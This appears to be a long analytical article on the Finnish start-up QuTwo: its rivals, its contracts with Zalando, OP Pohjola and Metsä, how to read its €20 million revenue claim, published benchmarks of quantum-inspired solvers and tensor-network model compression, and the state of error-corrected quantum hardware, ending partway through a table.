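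Strangeworks is the closest match to QuTwo. The American company, founded in 2018, runs a platform that gives access to more than 40 technologies, including quantum processors, quantum-inspired methods and classical solvers. Strangeworks' *Prepare for Quantum Advantage* also advertises experts who work inside the customer's team and short projects with a fixed scope and budget. QuTwo's large partnerships are a bigger commitment, but the basic offer of mixed hardware and expert help is much the same.

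The idea goes back at least to September 2020, when Fortune's *Startup debuts software to help any company use quantum algorithms* covered Zapata, a Boston company with similar software. Banks, including Spain's BBVA, were already using it to improve portfolios and assess risk, and Zapata hoped to move into logistics and supply chains.

Public services are another alternative. LUMI AI Factory (2026), part of a European programme, works with the LUMI supercomputer in Finland. In October it launched its first quantum services, which combine access to hybrid computing with expert support. Open-source tools also compete on the technical side. One is Divi, a library for building hybrid programs, which Qoro offers alongside its commercial products, according to The Quantum Insider's *Qoro Launches Cloud Platform For Parallelised Quantum-Classical Computing Simulation*.

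### What can a late entrant offer?

Access to many kinds of hardware won't distinguish QuTwo from Strangeworks, and QuTwo will find it hard to compete with Amazon or Microsoft on the price of computing. Its European base may help with customers who worry about depending on American technology. But several of the chips and quantum computers that QuTwo uses or plans to support are American, so these customers would reduce their dependence only on American software.

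QuTwo's better opportunity is in the work before and after the solver runs. A forestry company may not know exactly how much it costs to send a load to the wrong mill, or which of its planners' rules are flexible. QuTwo's engineers can find this out, connect the software to the company's data and check whether staff follow the resulting plans. Its founders also know how to sell AI projects to large companies, and those customers could add optimisation to an existing contract.

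If QuTwo did this for enough customers, it could build a record of which methods worked on which business problems, including the failures that vendors rarely publish. A router could use it to choose a good method without trying them all each time, and a new competitor couldn't quickly copy the record. But QuTwo would need contracts that let it reuse what it learns, and honest comparisons with good classical solvers. It would also need many similar problems, because a router could learn very little from ten partnerships on unrelated ones.

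Even a very good router is valuable only if the best method varies from task to task. If an ordinary solver is best almost every time, customers can buy that solver directly. They might still pay QuTwo to formulate their problems and connect their data, but that would be closer to Silo AI's old business of client projects than to selling an operating system.

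## Who has signed contracts, and for what?

Three companies have confirmed that they work with QuTwo: the fashion retailer Zalando, the bank and insurer OP Pohjola, and the forest-industry company Metsä Group. Only Zalando has disclosed a price. It has committed to spend at least €9 million over two years, but in its accounts for the first half of 2026 it reported only €0.4 million of work received so far.

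### Zalando

Zalando (2026) gives these figures in its half-year report, which the auditor KPMG reviewed. In January 2026 it signed a contract for "AI development and related services" with a company that a member of its supervisory board controls. It doesn't name the company or the member, but says the member joined the board in May. The company is almost certainly QuTwo, because Sarlin was the only new member that month, and in its invitation to the May meeting Zalando disclosed a business arrangement with QuTwo and no other significant tie to him.

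The minimum is €4 million for 2026 and €5 million for 2027. That is very little for Zalando, whose revenue was €12.3 billion in 2025, but €4 million would cover two-thirds of QuTwo's estimated €6 million annual payroll.

By the middle of the year, QuTwo had delivered only a tenth of the 2026 minimum. The project may have started slowly, or Zalando may have counted only the work done after 12 May, when Sarlin's election made QuTwo a "related party" whose dealings it has to disclose. In the second case, €0.4 million in seven weeks would be about €3 million a year, much closer to the minimum. A slow start is more likely, because Zalando gives the sum for the financial year 2026 and doesn't mention a later starting date. Zalando hasn't disclosed what happens if it uses less than the minimum.

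The money is meant to help Zalando build what it calls "lifestyle agents". When it nominated Sarlin in March, Zalando described them as AI that understands the context of a customer's life and offers help without waiting for a request. Such an agent might suggest an outfit in the right size to a customer with a summer wedding coming up. Zalando plans to build them by extending the Zalando Assistant, the chat tool in its shop.

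No separate product called a lifestyle agent seems to have launched, but the Assistant has become more like one. In ICTbusiness' *AI Is Reshaping Zalando From Within*, a summer 2026 interview, Zalando spokesman Gilbert Kreijger says the Assistant has access to a customer's account history and the products they are viewing. It can put items in the shopping bag, and recent versions can search the web for trends and work from a customer's photo. More than 10 million people used it in the first quarter. Between January and June, "high-value interactions", such as liking an item or adding it to the bag, rose by 63 per cent.

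That increase isn't evidence that QuTwo's work had an effect. Kreijger doesn't mention QuTwo, and the number of interactions would also rise if more people used the Assistant. At an assumed €1,000 a day, €0.4 million pays for 400 days of work, or about four people from February to June, on a tool that Zalando already had. OpenAI's *Zalando boosts the customer experience with its Assistant, powered by GPT‑4o mini* reports an earlier result, 23 per cent more product clicks than with the previous version, but the supplier was OpenAI, and the language model dates from 2024, before QuTwo existed.

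Sarlin's seat on the board matters for any later contract. Zalando's *Supervisory board competence profile* (2026) lists him as independent, with "no relevant connections" to the company. He holds 475,000 Zalando shares, according to the profile. They were worth about €10 million at the average price in Zalando's spring buyback of almost 14 million shares for close to €300 million. The profile classes Anders Povlsen, chief executive of the fashion group Bestseller, as not independent because of a business relationship. Zalando may treat the two men differently because QuTwo's contract is so small.

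The January contract is fairly good evidence of demand, because Zalando signed it before Sarlin joined its board. A renewal for 2028 would be weaker evidence if he were still on the board, since QuTwo's main owner would also help oversee Zalando's managers.

### OP Pohjola

OP Pohjola is Finland's largest provider of financial services. Its chief executive, Timo Ritakallio, told Global Finance that the joint unit in Helsinki was building a team of 60 specialists. He expects quantum computing and AI to improve risk management, the choice of investments and fraud detection. QuTwo is to set up a research unit designed for OP Pohjola and give it access to QuTwo OS.

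On its website, OP Pohjola describes its Quantum and AI Research Centre, probably the same unit, which develops quantum algorithms and AI agents for finance. OP Pohjola presents itself as the founder and mentions only "leading experts" as partners, without naming QuTwo.

Neither company has disclosed who will employ the 60 specialists, and QuTwo's income depends heavily on the answer. At €120,000 each, the team would cost €7.2 million a year. If QuTwo employed them all and charged OP Pohjola for their time, the contract would be larger than Zalando's. If most of them worked for the bank, QuTwo might earn only a fee for software and advice.

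It is also unclear whose software the unit will use in the long run. OP Pohjola advertised for a product owner for its "Q platform", on which it wants to develop quantum applications and run them in daily business. The platform could be the bank's own version of QuTwo OS. But if OP Pohjola is building it itself, the bank is developing much of what QuTwo wants to sell to banks.

### Metsä Group

PITA (2026), a British paper-industry association, dates the Metsä announcement to 29 June. Metsä Group will use QuTwo OS and plans to start with wood purchasing and the converting lines at its tissue mills.

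A converting line turns large reels of base paper into finished products such as toilet rolls. Metsä wants to use AI to make these lines more efficient so that it can produce more on them. In wood procurement, it wants software to weigh many factors at once when deciding how to use wood from each forest. It aims to get more value from the wood and cut costs between forest and mill.

Metsä had sales of €5.8 billion in 2025, so a saving of 0.1 per cent of sales would be worth €5.8 million a year. That could justify a multi-million-euro contract even if the project never used a quantum computer. Metsä hasn't published a price, length or savings target for the contract, and no results have appeared since.

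The company already uses AI to predict forest damage and to price wood, so it has staff who can judge QuTwo's work and methods to compare it with. A published comparison would be more informative than a general claim of higher productivity, because a converting line can also improve through better maintenance or training.

QuTwo doesn't seem to have announced another customer since June. Press coverage of its February launch mentioned customers in energy and logistics, but none of the three named companies is in either business. QuTwo may have customers it hasn't named, or the energy and logistics companies may only have been in early talks or small trials.

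### How much of this work needs quantum methods?

Companies already do all of these tasks with ordinary software, so none of them requires a quantum computer. Some could benefit from quantum or quantum-inspired methods later.

| Task | Ordinary method | Possible role for quantum or quantum-inspired methods |
|---|---|---|
| Zalando's shopping agents | Language models and recommendation systems | Very small, perhaps in combining items |
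| OP Pohjola's fraud detection | Machine learning on past payments | Speculative |
| OP Pohjola's risk management | Simulation of many possible futures | Real in theory, on much better quantum computers |
| OP Pohjola's investments | Exact and approximate solvers | Possible when there are many yes-or-no choices |
| Metsä's converting lines | Machine learning on sensor data | Possible in scheduling orders, not in predicting faults |
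| Metsä's wood procurement | Exact and approximate solvers | Possible when loads or trucks affect one another |

Risk management has the clearest theoretical case for quantum computing. A bank can estimate its possible losses by simulating thousands of futures and seeing how much it loses in each. To make the estimate ten times more precise, it has to run a hundred times as many simulations. A quantum algorithm called amplitude estimation would need only about ten times as many steps. But the algorithm requires long calculations with very few errors, which today's quantum computers can't do for a bank's real portfolio.

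A small change to an investment problem can change the best method for solving it. When a fund may divide its money among 500 shares in any proportions, ordinary software can find the lowest-risk mix for a given expected return in seconds. Requiring the fund to hold exactly 30 of the 500 creates about 10⁴⁸ possible selections. The problem then suits a QUBO, because each share is a yes-or-no choice and pairs of shares add to the risk when their prices move together. Exact solvers can still handle many problems of this kind, so OP Pohjola would have to test the alternatives on its own data.

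For Zalando, even putting together an outfit is easy once a recommendation system has narrowed the choice. A laptop can score all 8,000 combinations of 20 jackets, 20 pairs of trousers and 20 pairs of shoes in a fraction of a second. Zalando's contract, the only one with a known price, therefore has the least use for quantum methods.

Metsä describes "next-generation AI" in the project as software that considers more variables and improves several parts of a complex system together. This is close to ordinary optimisation, which forest companies have used in planning for decades. The project could still be new for Metsä if QuTwo connects decisions that separate departments now make, but the gain would come mainly from the shared data and the mathematical model.

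### Contracted, recognised and received revenue

QuTwo's claim of €20 million in contracts is much easier to interpret with Zalando's figures. A contract produces three different amounts:

- Contracted revenue is what the customer has agreed to pay. Zalando's contract was worth at least €9 million on the day the two companies signed it.
- Recognised revenue is the part QuTwo has earned by doing the work. On Zalando's figures, this was about €0.4 million by the middle of 2026.
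- Received revenue is the cash that has reached QuTwo's bank account. Zalando hasn't disclosed this amount.

A customer can pay before or after the work is done. If Zalando had paid €2 million in advance, for example, QuTwo would have €2 million in the bank but only €0.4 million in recognised revenue. It would record the other €1.6 million as a liability, because it would still owe Zalando that work.

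Reports differ on the timing and meaning of the €20 million. The Next Web, citing the news site Sifted, reports €20 million in future contracts at the launch. Tech.eu reports more than €20 million in contracted revenue since the launch, and Quantum Computing Report says QuTwo reached that amount within two months of launching. The developer news site daily.dev repeats a figure of $23 million in "committed revenue", which is €20 million converted to dollars.

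AI World includes the Zalando deal in the €20 million, and Zalando signed in January, before QuTwo launched on 5 February, so at least part of the total predates the launch. The €20 million is most likely a running total of all signed contracts, most or all of it from before the launch. If Sifted's figure for February is right, the total barely grew by May, so the €20 million doesn't represent new sales over those three months.

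The Next Web's introduction goes further, describing customers as "already paying tens of millions". This is very probably wrong. The phrase resembles Sarlin's remark, quoted by the AI news site AIChief, about "large design partnerships which are in the tens of millions". He was describing the size of the partnerships, not payments. Zalando accounts for up to 45 per cent of a €20 million total at its minimum commitment, and QuTwo had done only €0.4 million of that work. To have paid tens of millions by May, customers would have had to pay for almost everything in advance.

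Subtracting Zalando's €9 million leaves about €11 million for OP Pohjola and any customers QuTwo hasn't named. The Metsä contract is probably not part of that sum, because the companies announced it nearly eight weeks after the round. QuTwo doesn't seem to have published a newer total.

It is also unclear how much of the remaining €11 million is committed. Zalando's figure is a minimum commitment, but companies sometimes count the full value of contracts that a customer can cancel or extend. If half of the €11 million depended on OP Pohjola approving a second phase, the committed total would be €14.5 million.

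QuTwo's annual accounts should eventually show its revenue, though probably not how much came from software and how much from its engineers' time. Finnish limited companies have to file their accounts with the trade register, normally within eight months of the end of the financial year. Accounts for 2025 would help little, because that year ended before Zalando signed. If QuTwo uses calendar years, its accounts for 2026 are due by the end of August 2027.

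### Is QuTwo selling a product or projects?

So far, QuTwo seems to sell mainly research and development projects. Zalando describes its purchase as consultancy in one document and AI development in another. Neither document mentions QuTwo OS. OP Pohjola is getting a custom research unit. This resembles Silo AI's early client projects.

The size of the contracts is consistent with this. If QuTwo earns the €20 million over two years, the length of Zalando's contract, that is €10 million a year, or about €200,000 for each of 50 employees. A good specialist consultancy could earn about as much per employee without owning any product.

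QuTwo says it uses design partnerships to build the product. That makes sense, because a start-up can't easily guess how a paper mill plans its work, and it is better to be paid while learning. OP Pohjola and Metsä are also both due to use QuTwo OS, so QuTwo has something to offer customers besides its engineers.

Whether QuTwo is building a product or running a consultancy depends on how much work it can reuse. Suppose a first timber-planning project takes 20 people for a year. QuTwo is building a product if a similar project for another forest company takes five, because the data connections and mathematical model already exist, but it is running a consultancy with some useful tools if the second project takes 18. Who owns the results of the Metsä project will affect how much QuTwo can reuse, and neither company has disclosed this.

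QuTwo can reuse only some of its work across its three known customers. Investment selection at OP Pohjola and wood procurement at Metsä could share solvers and the software that tests them, though their data and rules differ. Zalando's shopping agents need mostly language-model work, which QuTwo could reuse for another retailer but hardly for wood procurement.

When QuTwo launched, The Quantum Insider reported that the startup was betting on companies paying now to learn what quantum computing could mean for them later. OP Pohjola's research centre fits that description well, but Zalando and Metsä are paying for help with shopping and production that they could use without a quantum computer. Their contracts are therefore weak evidence of demand for quantum software.

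## Do quantum-inspired methods beat ordinary ones?

Quantum-inspired methods beat ordinary ones on some problems, mostly ones with few rules about which answers are allowed. On work closer to what QuTwo's customers need, ordinary methods mostly do better in published tests. When the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo tested five versions of a small portfolio problem, the commercial solver Gurobi found the best answer in under ten seconds every time. A quantum-inspired solver needed at least 17 minutes and twice found no valid answer.

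### What "quantum-inspired" covers

People often explain "quantum-inspired" as simulating quantum behaviour, as Quantum Computing Report does for QuTwo, but the explanation fits only some of the methods. The term covers three families:

- Tensor networks, the chains or webs of small tables, can simulate some quantum systems. But an engineer who uses one to compress a language model isn't simulating anything quantum.
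- Physics-based solvers treat each yes-or-no decision as an object that the other objects push and pull until they all settle. The motion they calculate is usually classical, like that of a ball rolling into a valley.
- Quantum-derived algorithms start from a method written for a quantum computer and replace its quantum steps with random sampling from ordinary data.

These families have little in common beyond their origins, so the success of one isn't evidence that another works. QuTwo doesn't seem to have disclosed which of them it uses.

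### Compressing a table of weights

The 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights in the earlier compression example holds exactly 16,777,216 numbers. A tensor is a table that can have more than two directions, and an engineer can replace the weights with two tensors in four steps:

1. Write each row number as two digits in base 64, which works because 64 × 64 = 4,096. Row 130 becomes (2, 2), since 130 = 2 × 64 + 2. Do the same with the column numbers.
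2. Rearrange the weights into a new 4,096 by 4,096 table. The first row digit and first column digit together label its rows, and the two second digits label its columns. Every weight moves, but none changes.
3. Break the new table into patterns with a singular value decomposition (SVD). Each pattern is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, and adding up all 4,096 patterns gives the table back. The SVD lists them from strongest to weakest.
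4. Keep the strongest 256 patterns and throw away the rest.

The result is two tensors, A and B, of 64 × 64 × 256 numbers each. Together they hold 2,097,152 numbers, an eighth of the original. To recover the weight in row (i₁, i₂) and column (j₁, j₂), the computer adds up 256 products:

W(i₁i₂, j₁j₂) ≈ Σₖ A(i₁, j₁, k) × B(k, i₂, j₂)

The 256 is the link size, which physicists call the bond dimension. It sets how many patterns the tensors can combine. With a link size of 1, every weight would be one number from A times one from B, which is far too crude. With a link size of 4,096, the result would be exact, but the tensors would hold twice as many numbers as the original table. This method saves space only when the link size is below 2,048.

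The model loses more accuracy when the discarded patterns are stronger. If they accounted for 5 per cent of the sum of the table's squared weights, the typical error would be about 22 per cent of a typical weight. If the weights were random noise, the best 256 patterns would capture only about a fifth of that sum, and the compressed table would be nearly useless. Compression can work because trained weights have more structure than noise.

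Average error can also be misleading. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2026) examines "super-weights", single numbers so important that removing one can ruin a model's output. An ordinary SVD of a table from Meta's Llama 2 7B needed at least 1,500 patterns to restore the super-weight it contained.

Plain low-rank factorisation, the method in the earlier example, gives the same saving here, because 64 × 64 × 256 equals 4,096 × 256. With only two tensors, both methods perform one SVD and keep 256 patterns, but the tensor method rearranges the weights first. Rearranging improves accuracy if it raises the share of the table's strength in the first 256 patterns, but there is no general reason to expect it to raise that share rather than lower it.

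Longer chains give different counts. *Compressing Transformer Language Models via Matrix Product Operator Decomposition* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which uses an SVD to split off one tensor and then repeats the step on what remains. Each tensor in the middle of the chain has two links, so its size grows with the square of the link size.

Zagitov and colleagues compared tensor and matrix methods for compressing several language models. At equal compression, the tensor methods never did better. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, contains 128 sub-networks called experts, which should suit tensor methods because the experts might share patterns. On that model, a matrix method stayed close to the original's quality, while the tensor method fell well behind. The baselines were strong because they included several recent matrix methods that use sample data to limit the loss of quality. But the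 team only lightly retrained the compressed versions of the older models, and more retraining might have narrowed the gap.

*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports a worse result for a related approach on small language models. At the accuracy the researchers required, their best "compressed" model was larger than the original.

### Multiverse's CompactifAI

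Multiverse Computing's own researchers wrote most of the main paper on its compression tool. In *CompactifAI*, Tomut, Jahromi and colleagues (2024) replaced many of the tables of weights in Llama 2 7B with chains of tensors and briefly retrained the model on chat data. They compared the compressed model with the original and with quantised versions. The last two columns give scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

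| Version | Memory | Parameters | Knowledge | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32 bits per weight | 27.1 GB | 7bn | 46.41 | 23.05 |
| Quantised to 4 bits | 3.4 GB | 7bn | 45.53 | 22.44 |
| CompactifAI | 4.1 GB | 2.1bn | 45.32 | 22.58 |
| CompactifAI and quantisation | 2.1 GB | 2.1bn | 44.16 | 17.74 |

Tomut and colleagues summarise the last row as a 93 per cent cut in memory with a 2 to 3 per cent drop in accuracy. The saving is real, but it looks larger than it would against a 4-bit model because they measure it from a 32-bit one. Ordinary 4-bit quantisation already removes 87 per cent of the memory. Adding CompactifAI cuts the remaining memory by 38 per cent but lowers the maths score by almost a quarter.

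Without the extra quantisation, the CompactifAI model was larger than the ordinary 4-bit one and scored lower on four of the five tests. But the CompactifAI models answered about 25 per cent faster than the original, while the 4-bit model was 13 per cent slower, perhaps because the GPUs handled 4-bit numbers badly.

The baseline was a standard quantisation library, and the researchers retrained only their own models. They also left out the most informative comparison, a plain low-rank factorisation of the same size with the same retraining. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the result comes from tensor networks rather than from cutting parameters and retraining.

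The French IT services company Sopra Steria ran an outside test. In *Accuracy and Consumption analysis from a compressed model by CompactifAI*, Fovet, Chamoli and colleagues (2025) put 104 questions to Llama 3.1 8B and to a compressed version on the same machine. The compressed model used 30 per cent less energy when they limited answers to 200 tokens (pieces of words) and 39 per cent less with a limit of 1,000.

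Part of the larger saving came from shorter answers. The compressed model used about 26 per cent less energy per token and wrote 18 per cent fewer tokens. Its answers were about as good on most measures, though its score for factual correctness fell from 0.607 to 0.573 with the shorter limit. Fovet and colleagues had previously saved 20 to 30 per cent of energy with quantisation, but lost more accuracy. Their study is good evidence that CompactifAI works, but because they didn't test the two methods side by side, it is only weak evidence that CompactifAI is better than cheaper alternatives.

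Multiverse's newer result is more impressive. Multiverse Computing (2026) reduced gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, from 117 billion parameters to 59 billion. The company reports that the smaller model, HyperNova 60B, matched the original on three reasoning tests. The model's memory use fell from 61 GB to 32 GB, according to TechRadar's *Rewriting the blueprint, not removing bricks*. At 61 GB, the original already used only about four bits per parameter, so this saving comes on top of quantisation.

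It is less clear that tensor networks made HyperNova smaller. The original model consists largely of experts, only a few of which work on each token. The original uses about 5.1 billion parameters per token and HyperNova uses 4.8 billion, according to Multiverse Computing's model card, *HyperNova-60B*. If Multiverse had shrunk every expert by half, that number should have fallen much further. The figures fit better with removing whole experts, an ordinary form of pruning.

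In June, Multiverse Computing (2026) announced that HyperNova was one of only two models in the best part of the testing firm Artificial Analysis's chart of intelligence against size. This independent ranking shows that HyperNova is good for its size, but it doesn't compare CompactifAI with other ways of shrinking the same model.

### How physics-based solvers work

Simulated bifurcation is one of the best-known physics-based solvers. Hayato Goto, Kosuke Tatsumura and Alexander Dixon adapted it from an idea for a quantum computer made of oscillators, but their version is entirely classical, as *A Matched Evaluation of QUBO Action Models and Defensive Remediation* (2026) explains.

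In the timber problem, the solver would give each load a number that starts near zero. A positive number means mill 1 and a negative number means mill 2. The gain from sending a load to mill 1 pushes its number up, and the cost for each pair of loads sent there pushes both their numbers down. The solver gradually changes a setting until zero becomes unstable, like the top of a ridge with a valley on each side, and each number rolls to one side. Load B has the smallest gain, so its number should end up negative, which leaves A and C at mill 1.

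The solver can update all the numbers at once, so it runs well on a GPU. When each decision affects only a few others, the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of decisions, according to *Regularized Warm-Started Quantum Approximate Optimization and Conditions for Surpassing Classical Solvers* (2026). But a number can settle on the wrong value.

Fujitsu's Digital Annealer is closely related to simulated annealing, an ordinary method from the 1980s. Simulated annealing starts with a random plan and changes one decision at a time. It keeps every change that improves the plan and sometimes keeps one that makes it worse, though less often as the search goes on. Fujitsu's hardware speeds this up by checking many possible changes at once.

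Both methods normally need a QUBO with penalties, whereas Gurobi can take a planner's rules as they are.

### Tests against Gurobi and other strong solvers

Intesa Sanpaolo's test is the most relevant to OP Pohjola. In *Quantum-Inspired Risk Portfolio Optimization via Exponential Tilting*, Vitale, Cibrario and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve an existing trading portfolio by adding a few stocks, futures or options. There were limits on how many they could add and how much the portfolio's sensitivity to the market could change. The small version of the problem had 882 yes-or-no decisions, and they ran it with five scoring formulas.

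Gurobi found the best answer in under ten seconds in all five cases when given the problem in its original form. When the researchers rewrote the problem as a QUBO, Gurobi took between 20 seconds and about 11 minutes and missed the best answer once. Simulated bifurcation found the best answer twice, after 17 and 30 minutes, and came within 1.5 per cent of it once, after 36 minutes. In the other two cases it had found no valid answer after an hour and a half.

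They then tried a version with 11,676 decisions. Gurobi ran out of memory after about 15 minutes on the original form but still returned a good answer. It came within 0.85 per cent of that answer in less than three minutes on the QUBO form. Simulated bifurcation again found no valid answer. The QUBO form therefore helped on the larger problem, but only with an ordinary solver.

The bank would benefit from whichever method is best, so it had little reason to favour Gurobi. The comparison isn't exact, because Gurobi ran on 15 CPU cores and simulated bifurcation ran on a different machine with a GPU. The researchers also found simulated bifurcation hard to tune. A specialist might have got more from it, but would have had to make it at least 100 times faster to match Gurobi on the small problem.

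*Quantum Optimization Benchmarking Library* (Koch, Bernal Neira and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, with ten types of problem that are hard for classical solvers. The researchers came from universities, IBM, the energy company E.ON and the quantum software company Kipu Quantum, among others. In one problem type, called market split, a company wants to divide its customers between two sales teams so that each team gets exactly half the sales of every product. The company makes a yes-or-no decision for each customer, and each product adds another total that has to match.

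Koch and colleagues compared Gurobi on eight CPU cores with ABS2, a GPU-based QUBO solver similar to those that companies sell as quantum-inspired. ABS2 was very fast on small problems but solved none with more than 50 decisions, while the largest Gurobi solved had 60. They say they didn't put much effort into tuning either approach, so these results are only a starting point.

An ordinary algorithm designed for this kind of problem did far better than both. *Solving the Market Split Problem with Lattice Enumeration* (Wassermann, 2025) solved problems from the library with up to 130 decisions on a standard computer. *SailSearch* (2026) reports using two CPU cores, for at most 24 hours per run, to solve 18 market-split problems that nobody had reported solving without a GPU. So a quantum-inspired solver that beats Gurobi on a particular problem may still lose to a specialised method.

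*Comparing classical and quantum QUBO solvers* (Hellstern, Schacht and Zaefferer, 2026) reports a university test on 180 QUBOs of 14 to 48 decisions. Gurobi matched the best known answer on every one and proved 176 of those answers optimal within ten minutes. The test also included a tensor-network solver, which could get stuck on a wrong answer unless the researchers restarted its search.

They also built harder artificial problems with a hidden best answer. In the usual version of these problems, the best answer is "no" to every decision, which can make it easy for some solvers to find. When the researchers moved the answer to a random place, Gurobi found it in only four of ten problems with 48 decisions. A method called parallel tempering solved all ten in every run, with a one-minute limit. It runs several annealing searches at once, each with a different chance of accepting worse plans,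 and swaps plans between them. Parallel tempering is an ordinary classical method, so this result doesn't show an advantage for quantum-inspired computing. Gurobi is also a general-purpose solver, and Hellstern and colleagues point out that a specialised exact method might have done better.

### Where quantum-inspired solvers do win

The best results come from problems such as Max-Cut, where the goal is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between them. Every division is allowed, so the solver needs no penalties for invalid answers. Shaglel, Kirsch and colleagues tested Fujitsu's Digital Annealer on Max-Cut in *A comprehensive benchmark of an Ising machine on the Max-Cut problem* (2025). The machine's second generation found a better division than the best classical methods on about 69 per cent of a selected group of problems, and the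 third on about 61 per cent.

Their baseline was strong because they chose the best performers from MQLib, a public library of methods for this kind of problem. But several of the researchers work for Fujitsu, and the group tested only part of the benchmark. They left problems with many rules for future work.

*Community detection by simulated bifurcation* (2025) also reports that its solver, using only one GPU, beat Gurobi at finding closely connected groups within a network. But Gurobi isn't the hardest program to beat at this task, because specialised programs for it have existed for years.

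Developers' own tests warrant more caution. *A Novel Solver for QUBO Problems* (2025) presents QIS3, which its developers call quantum-inspired, although it also borrows from exact classical methods. It found the best division in 15 of 16 Max-Cut problems but only matched Gurobi and simulated annealing on another standard type of problem.

Speed can be an advantage even when the final answer is slightly worse. On one set of problems in *Recent quantum runtime (dis)advantages* (2025), simulated bifurcation reached good answers nearly ten times faster than simulated annealing, which eventually found better ones. A delivery company replanning routes within seconds of a road closure might prefer the faster method, while a bank rebalancing a portfolio overnight would probably wait for the better answer.

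Metsä's wood procurement looks more like the bank's problem than like Max-Cut. Trucks have maximum loads, mills need particular kinds of wood and deliveries have to arrive on time. These constraints would all become penalties in a QUBO. If Metsä mainly needs a valid, near-optimal plan, a solver such as Gurobi is the natural starting point.

### Tang's recommendation algorithm

The third family began with an attempt to prove a quantum advantage. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that was exponentially faster than any known classical method. *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) presents a classical algorithm that is nearly as fast, which Tang found while trying to show that no classical algorithm could match the quantum one.

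The data is a table with a row for each customer and a column for each product. Both algorithms assume that customers' tastes fall into a few types, so a small number of patterns describes most of the table. The quantum algorithm loads a customer's row into a quantum state, keeps the part that fits the main patterns and measures it. The measurement picks a product with probability proportional to the square of its predicted score.

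To load the data quickly, the quantum algorithm needs the table in a special tree that stores running totals of the squared entries. Tang realised that an ordinary computer can use the same tree to pick entries at random with the right probabilities. The classical algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick a small sample of rows and columns, favouring those with large entries.
2. Find the main patterns of taste in that sample.
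3. Estimate how well the customer fits each pattern, again from random samples.
4. Pick a product at random in proportion to the square of its predicted score.

The algorithm doesn't simulate a quantum computer. Its running time depends only on the logarithm of the table's size, so doubling the number of customers adds about one step to each lookup. The quantum algorithm therefore lost its exponential advantage. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) calls such results "dequantization".

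The proven upper limit on the running time also grows with the twelfth power of the number of patterns and of the accuracy, so halving the permitted error multiplies the limit by 4,096. Tang considered the algorithm infeasible to use directly.

Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues (2019) found in *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* that such algorithms run much faster than these limits suggest, but still too slowly to be useful on real data. They tested Tang's method on film ratings and a related equation-solving method on the other two problems. The direct method is a full singular value decomposition (SVD).

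| Test | Size of table | Quantum-derived | Direct | Typical error of quantum-derived answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio of S&P 500 shares | 475 × 475 | 114 s | 0.15 s | 74% |
| Film ratings | 611 × 9,724 | 156 s | 2 s | 71% |
| Artificial table with 5 patterns | 40,000 × 20,000 | 2,470 s | 5,193 s | 9% |

The researchers worked mainly at Xanadu, a Canadian company that builds quantum computers, and wrote the code in Python without trying to make it as fast as possible. Better code would shorten the running times but wouldn't fix errors above 70 per cent.

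The win on the artificial table came against a weak baseline. The direct method calculated a full SVD, although the table had only five patterns and ordinary methods can look for just the strongest few. The quantum-inspired method spent about 900 of its 2,470 seconds on steps from the quantum algorithm that ordinary multiplication could have replaced in seconds. The time saved came from randomly sampling rows and columns, a classical technique that Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Santosh Vempala published in 1998.

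Later work has improved the theory, but *Fast and Practical Quantum-Inspired Classical Algorithms for Solving Linear Systems* (2023) still describes the high powers in the running times as an obstacle to practical use. Nothing in these results suggests that Zalando should replace its existing recommendation software with the quantum-inspired algorithm. Quantum-inspired algorithms have been more useful for checking whether a promised quantum speed-up is real.

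### Has QuTwo published a comparison?

QuTwo doesn't seem to have published a test of its software against Gurobi or any other strong solver. It may have run such tests privately for customers, and a design partnership would be a good setting for them.

The published results partly support the idea behind QuTwo OS. Gurobi, parallel tempering, the Digital Annealer and a specialised market-split algorithm each did best on different problems, so choosing among solvers can be worthwhile. But most of these methods were ordinary, and software could choose among those without including any quantum-inspired ones.

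Choosing a solver in advance is also difficult. Hellstern and colleagues tried to predict which one to use from measured features of their problems, such as how densely the decisions affect one another. They didn't find a useful rule, though their problems were small and mostly artificial.

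## When could quantum computers be useful to QuTwo's customers?

Quantum computers probably won't be useful to QuTwo's customers before the 2030s, and they may never be useful for some of the work that its three known customers have bought. IBM and Quantinuum both plan error-corrected machines for 2029, but IBM's would be far too small for the best-studied banking problem. Planning work such as Metsä Group's wood purchasing also has less to gain from quantum computing than it first seems.

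### How good is the hardware?

On a good machine, an operation on two physical qubits fails about once in a thousand tries, but useful calculations need many millions of operations. Engineers therefore combine physical qubits into one logical qubit and repeatedly check them for errors and correct them. This works only if the physical qubits are reliable enough, because every extra qubit can also fail.

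Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios computer is well past that point. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used it to store a logical qubit in 13, then 37, then 73 physical qubits. Each increase cut the error rate about twelvefold, and the largest version made about five errors per million rounds of correction. That last figure is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be three or nine errors per million rounds.

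The figure Quantinuum (2026) announced, "just five errors in a million operations", is for storing a logical qubit, not for calculating with it. Operations on two logical qubits, each made of 37 physical qubits, failed about seven times in 100,000. Helios is too small to repeat that test with the 73-qubit version.

Five errors per million is still too many for a calculation of 100 million steps, which would have about 500 errors. If the twelvefold improvement continued, three more increases in size would lower the rate to about three per billion. Each logical qubit would then need 253 physical ones, so 200 logical qubits would need about 50,000, roughly 500 times as many as Helios has. More compact codes would reduce the number of physical qubits needed.

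A useful machine also needs T gates, the operations that make a calculation hard for a classical computer to simulate. In the usual designs, each T gate uses up a specially prepared "magic state". Lavasani and colleagues left magic states for later work. Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues at Google cut the error rate of magic states 40-fold, to about one in 10,000, but had to discard 92 per cent of their attempts (*Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor*, 2025).

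Some experiments use many more logical qubits with much weaker protection. *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (Dasu, DeCross and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with up to 94 logical qubits on Helios, and IBM announced 70 in July.

| Experiment | Logical qubits | After an error |
|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum, October 2026 | 1 | Software corrects the result |
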